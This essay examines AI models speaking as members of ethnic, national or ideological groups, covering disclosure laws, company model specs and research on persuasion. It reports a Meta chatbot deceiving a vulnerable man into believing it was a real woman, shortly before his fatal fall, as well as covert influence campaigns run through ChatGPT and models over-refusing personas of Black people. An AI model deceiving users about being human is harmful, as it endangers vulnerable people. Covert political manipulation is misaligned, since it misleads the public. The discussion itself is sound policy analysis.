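Novelists often write in the voices of people from other groups, and readers only sometimes call it theft. William Styron, a white Virginian, wrote *The Confessions of Nat Turner* (1967) in the voice of the enslaved man who led an 1831 rebellion. The novel won the Pulitzer Prize. In 1968 ten Black writers published a book of essays against it, while James Baldwin defended Styron, who spent years answering for the novel. The precedent supports allowing such voices, but it also shows that the practice was tolerable because it had a named author, a fixed text that critics could quote, and a public argument. A novelist who uses a model to draft a character and publishes under her own name keeps all three, while a company's chatbot, which words its replies differently for every user, has none unless the company supplies them.

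A second reply is that if models decline to be Black or Nigerian and otherwise carry on as before, users are left with a standard assistant that many people already perceive as white. The 2024 finding that several models refused "black person" more often than "white person" shows how a cautious rule can have this effect. Those who favor consistent refusal answer that the model should decline white personas too. That works for text, which can do without an ethnicity, but not for video, because viewers will assign an ethnicity to any realistic human face. If Nuance Labs had picked a white actress from its two hundred candidates, it would probably have avoided this particular criticism, and Goffney would not have got the job. If other companies respond by choosing white performers, Black performers will lose work.

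This makes the third reply, that members of the group should build the persona, attractive. Diallo (2026), in *Aisha*, describes a chatbot from the organisation Onyx Impact that centres Black identity and draws on Black sources. A project like this may have other faults, but the complaint that a company built a Black persona without Black people hardly applies to it.

Having a Black person in charge isn't enough, however. In March 2025 the musician will.i.am, who is Black, presented a persona from his company FYI.AI meant to embody a young Black woman. It produced lines such as "You know I gotta keep it real with you". *Qualcomm and Will.i.ams FYI.AI has a digital blackface problem* (2025) found the persona overly scripted, like a corporate AI straining to mimic Black culture. That is a criticism of caricature, which depends partly on how accurately a model portrays a group, and a founder's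 identity doesn't guarantee accuracy.

Consultation can also go out of date quickly. Jalloh observes that a licence covers what the actress agreed to today, not what her face may be used to say in two years or who may own the company by then. Community involvement is worth more if it includes a continuing right to change or withdraw the persona. Goffney's restrictions on Emma's topics are a small example of such control, though they protect Goffney's own separate identity and she never claimed to negotiate for anyone else. No contract would resolve Carroll's objection, because she doesn't want a simulated Black woman to exist for this purpose at all. Community input also cannot give a persona real experiences, so even a well-made one should not tell a patient that it has taken the tablets.

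### Citizens and believers

The testimony argument applies fully to national personas, because a model that says it is a Polish citizen claims a stake that no model has. A model can still argue for or against a Polish pension reform without claiming that it will receive a pension.

Alcoff's argument also applies to nations, as one of her own examples shows. After Manuel Noriega annulled Panama's 1989 election, President George Bush announced what the Panamanian people wanted and then invaded. Many Panamanians did want Noriega gone, but Bush's confidence in speaking for them helped justify a decision they had no part in. A persona that tells foreigners what "we Poles" will accept carries a milder version of the same risk.

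The appropriation argument varies more in strength, because it depends on the history between the two groups involved. Few Swedes would feel robbed if a Danish company's chatbot spoke as a Swede, but many Ukrainians would if a Russian company's chatbot spoke as a Ukrainian. A rule that treats all nationalities alike will not account for that history.

The case for refusing to speak as a group member hardly applies to ideologies, because socialists and conservatives want other people to repeat their arguments. Speaking for the group can still be a problem when a persona announces what "we conservatives" or "we socialists" have decided, since many members of both movements would disagree. The testimony argument applies only to invented biography, such as a claim to have run a bakery for twenty years until regulations closed it, or to have lost health insurance on the day the plant laid the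 speaker off.

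## The case for allowing the persona only when listeners know it is an AI

People who favour disclosure argue that a persona is wrong when it gives listeners a false belief about who is speaking. They conclude that a model may speak as a Nigerian, a Black man or a socialist as long as everyone it addresses knows that it is an AI. For example, a chatbot's story about running a bakery until regulations closed it can mislead only a listener who thinks that somebody ran the bakery.

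This principle quickly settles some of the five test cases. The language learner knows that an AI is playing the Turkish grandmother, and the student knows that an AI is arguing for conservatism and then for socialism, so both personas are fine. The researcher may simulate 500 voters, but must tell readers of the results plainly that nobody interviewed any voters.

The forum post is acceptable if a Black man publishes it about his own life. If the user isn't Black, or a program runs the account, the principle forbids the post unless it carries a label. A model usually can't tell these cases apart or attach a label that survives copying and pasting, so following the principle is mostly up to the person who publishes the text.

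### What a patient would need to know

In the health chatbot case, the company controls both the persona and the screen where patients meet it, so the company can disclose whatever it likes. Suppose the company names the chatbot Ada and has it tell patients that it is Nigerian. A patient might need to know that Ada is an AI, that its nationality is invented, and who runs it.

The most basic fact for listeners to know is that Ada is an AI. A patient who thinks Ada is a nurse in Lagos will assume it has training, memories and a professional duty towards her. A line at the top of the chat saying that Ada is an AI corrects this mistake if she reads it.

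Listeners who know that Ada is an AI can still be misled by its stated nationality, because people also use national words for products, as when they call a car French. A patient who hears that Ada is a Nigerian AI could reasonably infer that Nigerian engineers built it, that Nigerian doctors checked its advice, or that it knows what a pharmacy in Kano is likely to stock. If a firm elsewhere only added one line to a prompt, all of these inferences are false, and the AI label does not prevent them. The company would also have to say that Ada is a character with a Nigerian voice and explain where the medical advice comes from.

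The patient also has an interest in who is behind Ada, particularly if it recommends tablets that the company sells.

For ideological personas, who funds the chatbot usually matters more than the invented identity. A chatbot that consistently argues for conservative positions is conservative in about the only sense a chatbot can be, and the same is true of a socialist one. Listeners therefore don't need a warning that the label is fictional, though they do need to be told that any life story is invented. If a socialist chatbot defends rent control and a conservative one attacks it, listeners would also want to know whether a tenants' union or a landlords' association is paying.

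Read literally, the principle allows Ada to say "I took these in Lagos and felt fine" to a patient who knows that Ada is an AI, because that patient can't believe that software swallowed a tablet. But the claim then gives the patient no reason to take one, so it can reassure only someone who has forgotten that Ada is an AI. A sensible version of the principle would let the company keep Ada's accent and proverbs but require it to remove her invented medical history.

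### What the law requires

Several laws now require disclosure, and almost all of them concern whether a speaker or a piece of content is artificial. None of the laws in the table requires anyone to disclose that an AI's ethnicity or nationality is invented.

| Law | Who must disclose | To whom | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50(1) | Provider of a system that interacts with people | The people it interacts with | By the first interaction, unless it is obvious |
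| EU AI Act, Article 50(4) | Professional user who publishes a deepfake, or AI text on matters of public interest | The audience | By the first exposure |
| California bot law, in force since 2019 | Person who uses a bot deceptively to sell something or influence a vote | People in California whom the bot contacts online | No set moment, but disclosure removes liability |
| California companion chatbot law, passed in 2025 | Operator of the chatbot | Users who might reasonably take it for a human, and all known minors | For known minors, reminders at least every three hours by default |
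| New York companion law, in force since November 2025 | Operator of the companion | Its users | At the start, and at least every three hours |
| New York synthetic performer law, in force since June 2026 | Whoever produces the advertisement | Its viewers | In the advertisement |

The European duties are the broadest. Article 50 began to apply on 2 August 2026. According to *EU AI Act's Transparency Rules* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morgan Lewis, the only delay was for providers of older systems, who had until 2 December to add machine-readable marks to generated content.

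Under Article 50(1), providers must design their systems so that people are "informed that they are interacting with an AI system". Greenberg Traurig's *Deepfakes, Chatbots, AI-Generated Text* (2026), another law firm's summary, describes this as informing users of the system's "artificial, non-human nature". A provider is the organisation that develops a system and puts it on the market under its own name. Ada's company would probably count as one if it sells Ada as its own product, even though another firm trained the underlying model. Duties may also be split between a vendor and its customer, as in DLA Piper's (2026) example of a financial firm with a realistic avatar adviser on its website. The Act also covers companies outside the EU when people use their systems' output inside it.

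A provider can stay silent where it is obvious that a system is an AI, but guidelines the European Commission published in July 2026 keep this exception narrow. Ropes & Gray's *You Talkin to Me* explains that the test is whether this would be obvious to an average member of the system's actual audience, so a chatbot for elderly patients needs clearer disclosure than one for programmers. The notice must appear in the interface at first contact, and neither a sentence in the terms and conditions nor a vague label such as "agent" is enough. The guidelines aren't binding, though the Commission intends them to shape national authorities' enforcement. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

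Article 50(1) also covers bots in social media comment sections. Ropes & Gray add that if a provider can't be confident that an autonomous agent will avoid real people, it must make the agent disclose that it is an AI wherever such contact is reasonably foreseeable. This gives some protection to people who never chose to use an AI product.

Published text gets weaker protection. Article 50(4) applies to AI text "published with the purpose of informing the public on matters of public interest", such as politics or public health, but makes an exception for human review. If a model wrote a column about pension reform under the name of an invented Polish pensioner, the publisher would normally have to disclose that the text was AI-generated. The publisher would not have to do so if an editor with relevant expertise and real authority to reject the column reviewed it properly and somebody took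 editorial responsibility, even though the pensioner would still be invented. Private individuals have more freedom still, because the Act's definition of a deployer (a person or organisation using an AI system) excludes personal, non-professional use. A user who asks for a forum post beginning "As a Black man" would normally have no duty under this article.

For video, the guidelines define deepfakes broadly enough to include people who could plausibly exist. Most of the AI-generated Black women that the BBC found on Instagram and TikTok would probably qualify, so a compliant account would have to label them. The label would tell viewers that the woman is artificial, but not who decided to make her Black or why. Paul Weiss' *EU Finalises Transparency Rules for AI-Generated Content* notes that Article 50 "does not restrict what AI can be used for".

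Since September 2025, China's labelling rules have required services to put visible labels on many kinds of generated content, and have also required ordinary users to declare such content when they post it. These rules would apply to the forum post, at least on paper, whatever identity it was written under.

California's 2019 bot law, which is much narrower than its reputation, forbids people to use a bot "with the intent to mislead the other person about its artificial identity" only if they also mean to deceive that person about the content of the message in order to sell something or influence a vote. The law defines a bot as an automated account, so it doesn't cover a person who pastes a model's words into their own account. The commercial and electoral limits would also exclude much undisclosed persuasion, including the University of Zurich's experiment with AI personas on a Reddit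 debating forum, which was not meant to sell anything or influence a vote.

California's companion chatbot law, SB 243, has applied since January 2026, whether or not the operator intends to deceive. If a reasonable person would be misled into thinking that a companion chatbot is human, its operator must give a clear notice that it is "artificially generated and not human". Anyone harmed by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. An invented nationality can make the mistake more likely, since a chatbot that describes its school days in Enugu is easier to mistake for a person. However, the law excludes bots that businesses use only for customer service. New York's companion law requires a notice that the user is "not communicating with a human", even if no reasonable person would be misled. In Utah, for many consumer transactions, a business has to disclose its AI when a customer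 clearly asks, so the rule mainly helps customers who already suspect they are talking to one.

Some consumer laws do cover invented biographies. A US Federal Trade Commission rule in force since October 2024 bars businesses from creating testimonials that misrepresent whether the speaker exists or has used the product. "I took these in Lagos" could violate it if Ada is selling the tablets. California also prohibits AI products from implying that a licensed health professional is giving the advice, so Ada can't pose as a nurse there. These rules specifically cover product experience and professional status. A false nationality could still count as deceptive under general consumer law if it affected what people bought, but a regulator would have to prove that it did.

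Most information about who is behind a persona comes from laws other than Article 50. For instance, EU rules have required paid political advertisements to identify their sponsors since October 2025. Article 50 does not require an equivalent disclosure to a patient using Ada.

### What the AI companies require

Anthropic comes closest to making disclosure an absolute rule. Its January 2026 constitution lets developers give Claude a "custom AI persona" with another name and personality, and lets Claude decline to say which company's model a product uses. But developers cannot make Claude deny being an AI to someone who sincerely wants to know. The rule covers only sincere questions, so it allows fiction. If a user sets up a game in which Claude plays a human detective, Claude can stay in character when another character asks whether it is a machine, because the user already knows the answer.

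A rule that an AI must say it is an AI when asked doesn't help a patient who never thinks to ask. Anthropic's usage policy partly addresses this by requiring businesses with customer-facing chatbots to tell users at the start of a session that they are talking to an AI.

Nationality is less clear-cut. One defence of product personas is that the public knows companies put their own names on other firms' models, so calling Claude "Ada" fools hardly anyone. The public has no similar understanding about invented nationalities. If a patient sincerely asked Ada whether it grew up in Lagos, answering yes would be hard to reconcile with the constitution's wider rule that Claude should "basically never lie or actively deceive anyone it interacts with". However, Anthropic has a separate, explicit rule protecting disclosure of AI status, and a developer could argue that the upbringing is part of the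 character.

OpenAI has left more to developers. Under the October 2025 Model Spec, a model should not by default mislead "the user, developer, or third parties" by stating something false or withholding something important. This was a user-level default, so explicit instructions from a developer or a user could override it. In OpenAI's example, a developer didn't want users to learn that its bot, Fred, ran on GPT-4. When a user asked, the approved reply was that it wasn't sure and was "just a bot named Fred". That reply disclosed that Fred was a bot, but OpenAI's honesty rule, unlike Anthropic's, did not itself prevent a developer from removing the disclosure.

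A developer could have overridden the default with an explicit instruction such as "tell patients that you are Nigerian", and could have hidden the instruction further by marking it confidential. OpenAI preferred that its models refuse to answer questions about confidential instructions rather than lie, but it preferred a lie to revealing them. A patient who asked whether somebody had told Ada to say it was Nigerian might therefore have got no answer or, at worst, a false one. OpenAI warned that using its models to mislead others might break its usage policies, but the company would have had to catch such developers after the model had already complied.

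The same text contained a limited form of the disclosure principle. In one example, the model invents government statistics for a satirical article at a user's request, because a user with no "reasonable expectation of truth" isn't being lied to. That reasoning covers the novelist and the language learner, but not the forum post, where the user knows that the Black man is invented and the readers don't. The honesty default protected those readers, but the user could waive it even if he wanted to mislead them. Under the disclosure principle, the post could be acceptable only if its readers also knew that the man was invented.

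The October 2026 revision of the Model Spec gave honesty more prominence. *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (2026), a comparison with the August version by the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, reports that honesty and transparency are now one of the Spec's five main headings. The heading alone doesn't remove the developer's override, because OpenAI assigns authority rule by rule. For example, the same revision placed a new rule on human oversight at the root level and moved the rule on side effects down from root to user level. Mowshowitz found that explicit instructions can still override user-level principles. If the rule against lying is still a user-level principle, Fred's developer can still tell Fred to dodge the question.

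Two other changes concern people outside the conversation. The rule on side effects now requires explicit and specific permission before the model affects others in ways that go beyond social norms, 日本時事新聞 reports. Presumably the user or developer can give that permission, so a forum's readers would again depend on someone else's choice. A new default also has the model follow the social and professional norms of the setting. A doctor who invented an illness to reassure a patient would violate medical norms, and the same reasoning ought to count against Ada's malaria tablets.

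Google's policy on prohibited uses of its generative AI bars users from claiming that generated content is solely human work, or impersonating an individual without disclosure, "in order to deceive". It also bars misleading claims of expertise in areas such as health. A chatbot posing as a Nigerian doctor would clearly violate the policy. One posing as an ordinary Nigerian impersonates no particular individual, so the case against it would depend on whether it passes itself off as human.

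Meta similarly forbids users of its Llama models from representing the output as human-generated, but its rules for its own chatbots were looser. In August 2025 Jeff Horwitz of Reuters reported that Meta's internal standards did not restrict bots from telling users they were real people. He described Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old New Jersey man whose mind had weakened after a stroke. A Meta chatbot called Big sis Billie repeatedly assured him that it was real and invited him to an address in New York. He fell while hurrying to catch a train there and later died from his injuries. The chat had opened with a notice that AI generated the messages, but Billie's first few texts pushed it off the screen.

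His death is strong evidence that labeling a chatbot as an AI does not ensure that users know it is one. The notice appeared at first contact, as many disclosure rules require, but he still believed that a woman was waiting for him. Repeated reminders might have helped, but it would have helped more if the chatbot had refused to claim to be real, since that claim contradicted the notice.

xAI took another approach to transparency in May 2025, when it began publishing Grok's system prompts after an unauthorised change led the bot to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. Published prompts let outsiders check what character a company has written and hold the company responsible for the result. But few users will read them, and they don't include the instructions other developers write when they build on Grok.

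### True beliefs about the speaker and false ones about the group

A learner who knows that the Turkish grandmother is an AI may still come away thinking that Turkish grandmothers are all devout, superstitious and impatient for great-grandchildren. Disclosure corrects her belief about the speaker but not the stereotype. It could even make the stereotype more convincing, because she might dismiss one old woman as eccentric but assume that a model trained on a vast amount of text about Turkey is describing the typical case.

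Supporters of disclosure can reply that this is a different fault from deception and that, as on the permissive view, the remedy is a better portrayal. A learner who knows the speaker is an AI can also ask it to step out of character and tell her which of the grandmother's habits are common and which it made up for the scene. That question would make no sense to her if she thought she was chatting with a real woman in Izmir.

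The reply is right about deception, but it leaves the learner with a difficult task. A label doesn't show her which details to doubt, and if she knew enough about Turkey to spot them, she would be less likely to believe them. Turkish people could spot them, which is a reason to disclose who made the persona as well as that it is an AI, so that they know where to complain.

Disclosure also can't satisfy people who object to the persona itself, as Rebecca Carroll objected to Emma. Someone who accepts the disclosure principle has to say either that Carroll is mistaken or that an honest persona can still be objectionable for another reason.

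Campaigning raises the same difficulty. Suppose a named party runs a chatbot that introduces itself as an AI with the character of a retired Polish miner, and uses it in the month before an election to talk to retired Polish miners about their pensions. Every listener knows that the chatbot is an AI, that the miner is invented, and which party is paying. The disclosure principle permits this for parties of the left and the right, even if listeners still warm to the miner.

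## The case for refusing political persuasion aimed at a group

The party's chatbot, which plays a retired Polish miner, tells its listeners that it is an AI, that the miner is invented, and who is paying for it. People who judge requests by their purpose think a model should still refuse to play him. They would let a model play a retired miner in a novel, a language lesson or a rehearsal for a family argument, with whatever biography the scene needs. But they think a model shouldn't help anyone change the politics of a chosen group by exploiting the group's traits, even if the group knows this is happening.

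Philosophers disagree about whether open influence can be manipulative. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, in *Online Manipulation* (2019), define manipulation as hidden influence on someone's decisions, so a fully labelled miner persona would probably not count. The purpose view needs a definition like the one Robert Noggle gives in *Manipulative Actions* (1996), which is trying to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions worse by the influencer's own standards. By that definition, a party that knows miners' pensions are safe but uses a miner persona to frighten miners about them is manipulating them, whether or not the persona is labelled.

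It also needs a way to distinguish messages that exploit a trait from messages that address it. If true, "This bill cuts miners' pensions by a tenth" gives miners a reason to oppose the bill, and it is relevant to them because they are miners. "A miner who votes for that lot has forgotten who his friends are" appeals to loyalty, and any party could use it against any other.

Targeting can do harm even when every message is a fair argument, because it can hide contradictions that would be obvious in a speech to the whole country. If a party promises miners that it will protect their pensions and promises young taxpayers that it will cut those same pensions, only someone who sees both messages can notice the contradiction.

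### OpenAI's rule on political targeting

OpenAI wrote a version of this view into its Model Spec. In February 2025, Mowshowitz listed a rule against facilitating "the targeted manipulation of political views" among the Spec's highest-ranking rules. OpenAI (2025) placed the rule at root level in the October text, so no developer or user could waive it.

The rule bars advice, instructions and content "specifically designed to manipulate the political views of specific individuals or demographic groups". OpenAI gives three examples:

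- a question about how to turn Indian voters against their government
- a campaign advertisement that plays on young Americans' fears about the Chinese Communist Party
- a letter to 32-year-old Black men to convince them to support abortion bans.

Only the advertisement obviously appeals to fear. The model should refuse to write the letter even if it would contain only sound arguments. In practice, the rule treats persuasion aimed at a demographic group as manipulation, which is simpler to apply than Noggle's definition but covers much more.

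Persuasion for an "unspecified or broad audience" is acceptable, as long as it doesn't exploit a person's or group's characteristics to manipulate. For example, a user can get a persuasive speech on why Candidate X is the best choice in the coming election. This differs little from the forbidden examples. If the election is in India, the speech's audience is Indian voters, and the main difference is that the user hasn't said so.

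The rule also applies to users who ask to be persuaded. In OpenAI's example, a 41-year-old father of two daughters, who cares about AI policy and is leaning towards Candidate X, asks the model to change his view. The approved reply declines "tailored political persuasion" but offers information on AI policy, some points that may interest a parent, and the general case for the other candidate. Both a flat refusal and an argument built around his concerns would break the Spec. OpenAI applies the rule even to these requests because anyone could otherwise get around it "by pretending to be the person they want to manipulate".

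That is a good reason, and an honest father loses little, since he still gets the arguments and can apply them to his own life. An impostor also benefits, because he learns from the reply which subjects to raise with fathers of daughters.

The rule is easier to justify for ethnic groups than for political ones. Its examples concern race, nationality, age and sex, and the text leaves unclear whether conservatives or socialists are a "demographic group". Someone who argues for a carbon tax to conservatives by appealing to stewardship, or for nuclear power to socialists by appealing to secure union jobs, is starting from what the listeners believe, as good arguments usually do. An appeal to ethnicity is more suspect because being Black or Polish is not a belief, so it can't support a conclusion about abortion.

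The rule probably survives in the version of 29 October 2026. Newsroom America's and Constantin's accounts of that revision list many changes but not the rule's removal, and neither do OpenAI's notes on the smaller revision in August mention it. Mowshowitz found the company's "red line" commitments unchanged, including the commitment not to allow its models to be used for "targeted or scaled" manipulation. The rule's wording or rank could still have changed, so the details here are those of the October 2025 version.

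### The invented speaker

A rule about targeting governs who a message is for, but a persona changes who seems to be speaking. The table applies the October 2025 rule to four requests, two of which use an invented speaker.

| Request | Intended audience | Apparent speaker | Result under the targeting rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| A speech for Candidate X | All voters | The candidate | The model may write it |
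| A letter for an abortion ban | Black men aged 32 | The campaign | The model should refuse |
| A forum post for or against an abortion ban, beginning "As a Black man" | Anyone on the forum | A Black man | The rule doesn't clearly forbid it |
| A post beginning "I have voted Republican for forty years" or "I have been a socialist since I was sixteen", attacking the speaker's own side | Anyone on the forum | A disillusioned insider | The rule doesn't clearly forbid it |

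The third request arguably exploits Black readers' trust in a Black speaker, and so falls outside the exception for broad audiences. But the post may also persuade other readers. A white reader might accept a claim about policing from a Black man that he would dismiss from a white one, even though no one has targeted him by race. He would be persuaded by the speaker's false identity, which a rule about audiences barely addresses. OpenAI's honesty default did cover readers like him, but the user could waive it.

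Another part of the Spec widens the gap. The targeting rule appears under the heading of restricted content, and OpenAI tells its models to comply with limited requests to transform restricted content that a user supplies, including by translating or paraphrasing it. The reasoning is that someone who already has a text gains little from a new version of it. That is true of a translation for private reading, but not of a campaign that has one post by an invented Black man and wants fifty versions that don't look alike, because the campaign needs the variation. The word "limited" and the commitment against scaled manipulation both give a model grounds to stop, though neither sets the number of paraphrases at which it should.

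The 2026 revision may help here. OpenAI wants its models to use good judgment in situations their instructions don't explicitly cover, and Mowshowitz describes a longer discussion of following the spirit of instructions as well as the letter. A model following this guidance could conclude that a rule against manipulating groups is also a reason not to pose as their members. But it would have only the request to go on, and the honest Black man who wants help with his post would have sent a very similar one.

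### Usage policies

Companies also set usage policies, which bind customers whether or not the model notices a violation. The October 2025 Spec notes that OpenAI's policies prohibit political campaigning and lobbying, including generating political messages at scale. OpenAI's policies from that month also prohibit deceit and impersonation. A campaign that requests the "As a Black man" post therefore violates these policies, regardless of who reads it. So does a campaign that requests the speech for Candidate X, even though the model may write that speech for anyone who asks.

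OpenAI has to find these customers, usually after the model has done what they asked. Fortune (2025) reported in April that the company would stop testing models before release for their ability to persuade or manipulate people, and would instead rely on its terms of service and on monitoring how people used the models.

OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes an example of that monitoring. The company banned a cluster of ChatGPT accounts that originated in Russia and promoted the International Burke Institute, a self-described "expert community" based in Israel. The investigation began with AI-generated social media posts and led to a website with copied and misattributed academic work, an index of national "sovereignty" that favored Russia, and efforts to hide the operators' location. The campaign seems to have reached few people.

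A rule against targeting might have allowed many of those posts, since praise for a sovereignty index needn't be aimed at anyone in particular. The operation was a violation because it concealed who was speaking. OpenAI defines covert influence operations as deceptive attempts to sway opinion or politics "without revealing the true identity or intentions of the actors behind them". That definition covers using an invented Black man or Polish pensioner to influence politics, as well as an invented institute. In principle, it covers the posts that a targeting rule might miss, but OpenAI enforces it only by banning accounts, after the posts are public.

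Since September 2025, Anthropic's usage policy has allowed much ordinary political writing that it used to forbid, and has concentrated its restrictions on deception and voter targeting. It also bars customers from passing off Claude's output as a human's, so its rules cover both the audience a message targets and the speaker it claims to come from. Claude's constitution addresses the issue less directly. Its honesty rules apply to what Claude sincerely asserts on its own behalf, so Claude isn't lying when it drafts a post for somebody else to publish, and whether it should help depends on the likely harm to readers.

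Google and Meta use broader language. Google bans passing off generated text as human work, which would cover an invented voter, and separately bars misleading claims about democratic processes. Meta's policy for its Llama models prohibits disinformation and fake online engagement, and Facebook has its own rules against networks of fake accounts. But anyone can download Llama, and Meta can't monitor or suspend a copy on somebody else's computer. It can only look for accounts that post the results on its own platforms.

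These policies cover organised deception better than they cover one user's post. A man who falsely calls himself Black to win an argument about abortion isn't running a campaign or an influence operation. His post may break a general ban on deceit, but companies are unlikely to find it.

### Campaigns, languages and other tools

Campaigns addressed particular groups long before language models existed, and few people thought this was wrong in itself. In a 1960 television advertisement, Jacqueline Kennedy introduced herself in Spanish as Senator Kennedy's wife and asked viewers to vote for him. The advertisement was aimed at a group, but nobody could mistake her for a Mexican-American voter. If a model refuses to draft such a message because of its audience, but will write an untargeted post in the voice of an invented Mexican-American, it is refusing the more acceptable request.

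Defenders of the rule answer that cost used to limit targeting. A campaign in 1960 could afford only a few versions of its message, and it broadcast them where rivals and reporters could see them. With a model, a campaign can write a version for every combination of age, race and town, and deliver each one privately. OpenAI gives a similar justification, describing its restrictions as a cautious approach while its models' "persuasion capabilities advance". The company no longer tests those capabilities before release, which makes its justification less convincing. The justification also assumes that tailored messages persuade better than general ones. Testing that assumption requires separate experiments on targeting and on in-group messengers.

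The objection about minority languages is harder to answer. An English-language speech to voters in Minnesota counts as addressing a broad audience, but a message in Somali is for Somali speakers. A model that treats the Somali message as targeting denies the minority a service that it gives the majority. The rule's wording doesn't require this, because translating a general message into Somali doesn't exploit anyone's traits, and the provision for transforming a user's own text should cover even a leaflet that the campaign wrote for Somali voters. But a cautious model may refuse because the request mentions both an ethnic group and an election. Some models made a comparable mistake in 2024, when they refused a "black person" persona far more often than an "african-american" one.

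Instructing models to look for exploitation and giving them examples of acceptable outreach would reduce these mistakes. The October 2025 text had an example of acceptable persuasion aimed at a general audience but none aimed at a group. A Bengali leaflet explaining a party's position on family visas would have been a useful example.

Critics also say that refusal favours people with other tools. A national party can hire consultants who know how to talk to Polish miners, and a foreign intelligence service can run a downloaded model with no such rule. A tenants' association or rural gun club that depends on ChatGPT can do neither. OpenAI's exception for broad audiences reduces this disadvantage, since a small group can still get a good speech or leaflet. But if tailoring works well, some disadvantage remains, and if it works badly, the rule prevents little harm. Defenders of the rule must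 therefore believe that cheap targeting by everyone would do enough harm to outweigh the unfairness of leaving it to those who can pay. That is plausible for messages that exploit fear, but much less so for a gun club's letter to farmers or a tenants' association's letter to students about their rents.

Public opinion doesn't settle when AI systems should refuse this kind of persuasion. In a 2025 study, OpenAI found that people agreed about 80% of the time with rankings a model had made by applying the Spec. Political content was one of the areas where the disagreements clustered. Some of those who disagreed may have wanted more refusals and others fewer.

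### Whether models follow the rule

*SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) audited 16 models from six developers against the developers' published rules. It divided a version of OpenAI's Spec older than the October 2025 text into 46 statements and used GPT-4.1 to generate test prompts, keeping 20 per statement, or 920 in all. GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash then judged whether each response complied.

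GPT-4.1 followed OpenAI's rules 79% of the time according to the paper's introduction and 74% according to its results section. It did worse than its average on avoiding political manipulation. OpenAI's models did comparatively well on presenting varied political opinions. The two findings may be connected, because a model trained to argue any side on request has to detect when a request also names a target.

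The weak result is a warning sign, but it doesn't show how often GPT-4.1 helped real users to target voters. Ahmed and colleagues selected prompts to produce a spread of compliant and non-compliant responses, so difficult cases are more common in the set than in ordinary use. With only 20 prompts per statement, chance alone could easily move a single score by ten percentage points. The judges also made mistakes, sometimes because a rule was ambiguous, and careful people disagree about what "manipulate" means.

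These models are now old, and the later GPT-5 models seem to follow the Spec more closely overall in Guo and Wolfe's tests. But an average over the whole Spec can hide poor compliance in one area, as it did for GPT-4.1. Even a perfect score on the targeting rule wouldn't show how a model treats invented speakers. To test that, an auditor would have to keep the audience broad and the argument fixed, and request the same post from a named party, a Black man, a Polish citizen, a lifelong conservative and a lifelong socialist.

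## Whether people are persuaded more by an AI that seems to belong to their group

Much of the dispute over invented speakers depends on whether they persuade people. Opening a post about policing with a false "As a Black man" is dishonest, but it achieves little if readers give the argument the same weight whoever seems to have written it. If the phrase changes minds, campaigns have a reason to use it, and it affects readers' opinions about policing as well as their idea of who is talking.

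### Why shared membership might persuade

A retired Polish miner who reads online that a pension reform will leave him worse off may trust the writer more if the writer says he is a retired miner too, because he assumes they have the same interests. He may also read more carefully, because whatever happened to the writer's pension could happen to his. And he may feel some pressure to agree, since disagreeing with other miners about miners' pensions can look disloyal or foolish.

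An AI that passes for a miner could benefit from all of this, but one that says it is an AI should benefit less. It has no pension, so it shares no interests with the reader, and few people mind looking disloyal to a chatbot. It can still make the reform seem relevant, but it could do that without a persona by explaining how the bill affects miners. Experiments in which participants know they are talking to an AI may therefore understate how persuasive a hidden one could be.

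### Experiments with human speakers

The largest effects come from research on conformity. In the 1950s the psychologist Solomon Asch asked people which of three lines matched a fourth, after several actors had all given the same wrong answer. Abrams, Wetherell and colleagues (1990), in *Knowing what to think by knowing who you are*, ran a version with psychology students, in which the actors posed as students of either psychology or ancient history. Participants gave the wrong answer 58% of the time with the supposed psychology students and 8% of the time with the supposed history students, according to Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*. They compare these figures with a baseline of 32%, which probably comes from Asch's original experiments, for which they give the same figure, and not from a control group in the 1990 study.

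These percentages exaggerate how far group membership changes beliefs. They come from participants who answered aloud in front of the actors, and the gap was much smaller among those who answered privately. Somebody reading a forum post alone is closer to the private condition. Still, in a 1996 meta-analysis of 133 studies modelled on Asch's, Rod Bond and Peter Smith also found that people conformed less when the majority came from an out-group.

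A medical experiment is a better guide to decisions that matter to people. For *Does Diversity Matter for Health?*, Alsan, Garrick and Graziani (2019) recruited Black men at barbershops and flea markets around Oakland, California, and randomly assigned each of them to a Black or a non-Black male doctor. Each man chose from a set of free preventive tests after seeing a photograph of his doctor, and could change his choices after meeting the doctor. According to a summary by the research centre J-PAL, *Matching Provider Race to Increase Take-up of Preventive Health Services*, about 60% of the men with a non-Black doctor agreed to a body mass index measurement, and the figure was 16 percentage points higher for men with a Black doctor.

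The proportional increases were larger for more invasive tests. *How Greater Diversity in the Physician Workforce Would Reduce Racial Health Disparities* (Journal of Blacks in Higher Education, 2018) reports increases of 47% for diabetes screening and 72% for cholesterol screening.

When the men had seen only a photograph of their doctor, they chose a similar number of tests whichever doctor they expected to see. A difference appeared only after the consultation. The men were also 29% more likely to talk about other health problems with a Black doctor, so freer conversation may explain part of the result. Fewer than twenty doctors took part, so differences in individual skill could explain some of it too. If either explanation is right, a Black face or name on a health chatbot wouldn't be enough to produce the same benefit.

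Other research on patients is less consistent. In 2009 Salimah Meghani and colleagues reviewed 27 studies of whether minority patients did better with a provider of their own race. Nine found a benefit, eight found none and ten had mixed results.

A 2011 meta-analysis of psychotherapy by Raquel Cabral and Timothy Smith suggests one reason for the inconsistency. People can like and trust a speaker from their own group more without acting very differently. Clients preferred a therapist of their own race or ethnicity by 0.63 standard deviations, a unit based on how widely people's answers vary, and rated such therapists 0.32 standard deviations more favourably. Treatment with them went only 0.09 standard deviations better.

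Kevin Munger's Twitter experiment, *Tweetment Effects on the Tweeted* (2017), comes closer to an AI persona because he invented the speakers. He found 242 white men who had aimed a racist slur at other people and replied to most of them from accounts that seemed to belong to a white or a Black man, with many or few followers. Each reply asked the user to remember that such language hurts real people. Only the white accounts with many followers clearly reduced the men's use of the slur, by about 0.3 uses a day over the following week. A shared race therefore seems to have helped only speakers who also looked popular, though each group had only about fifty men, so this pattern could partly be luck.

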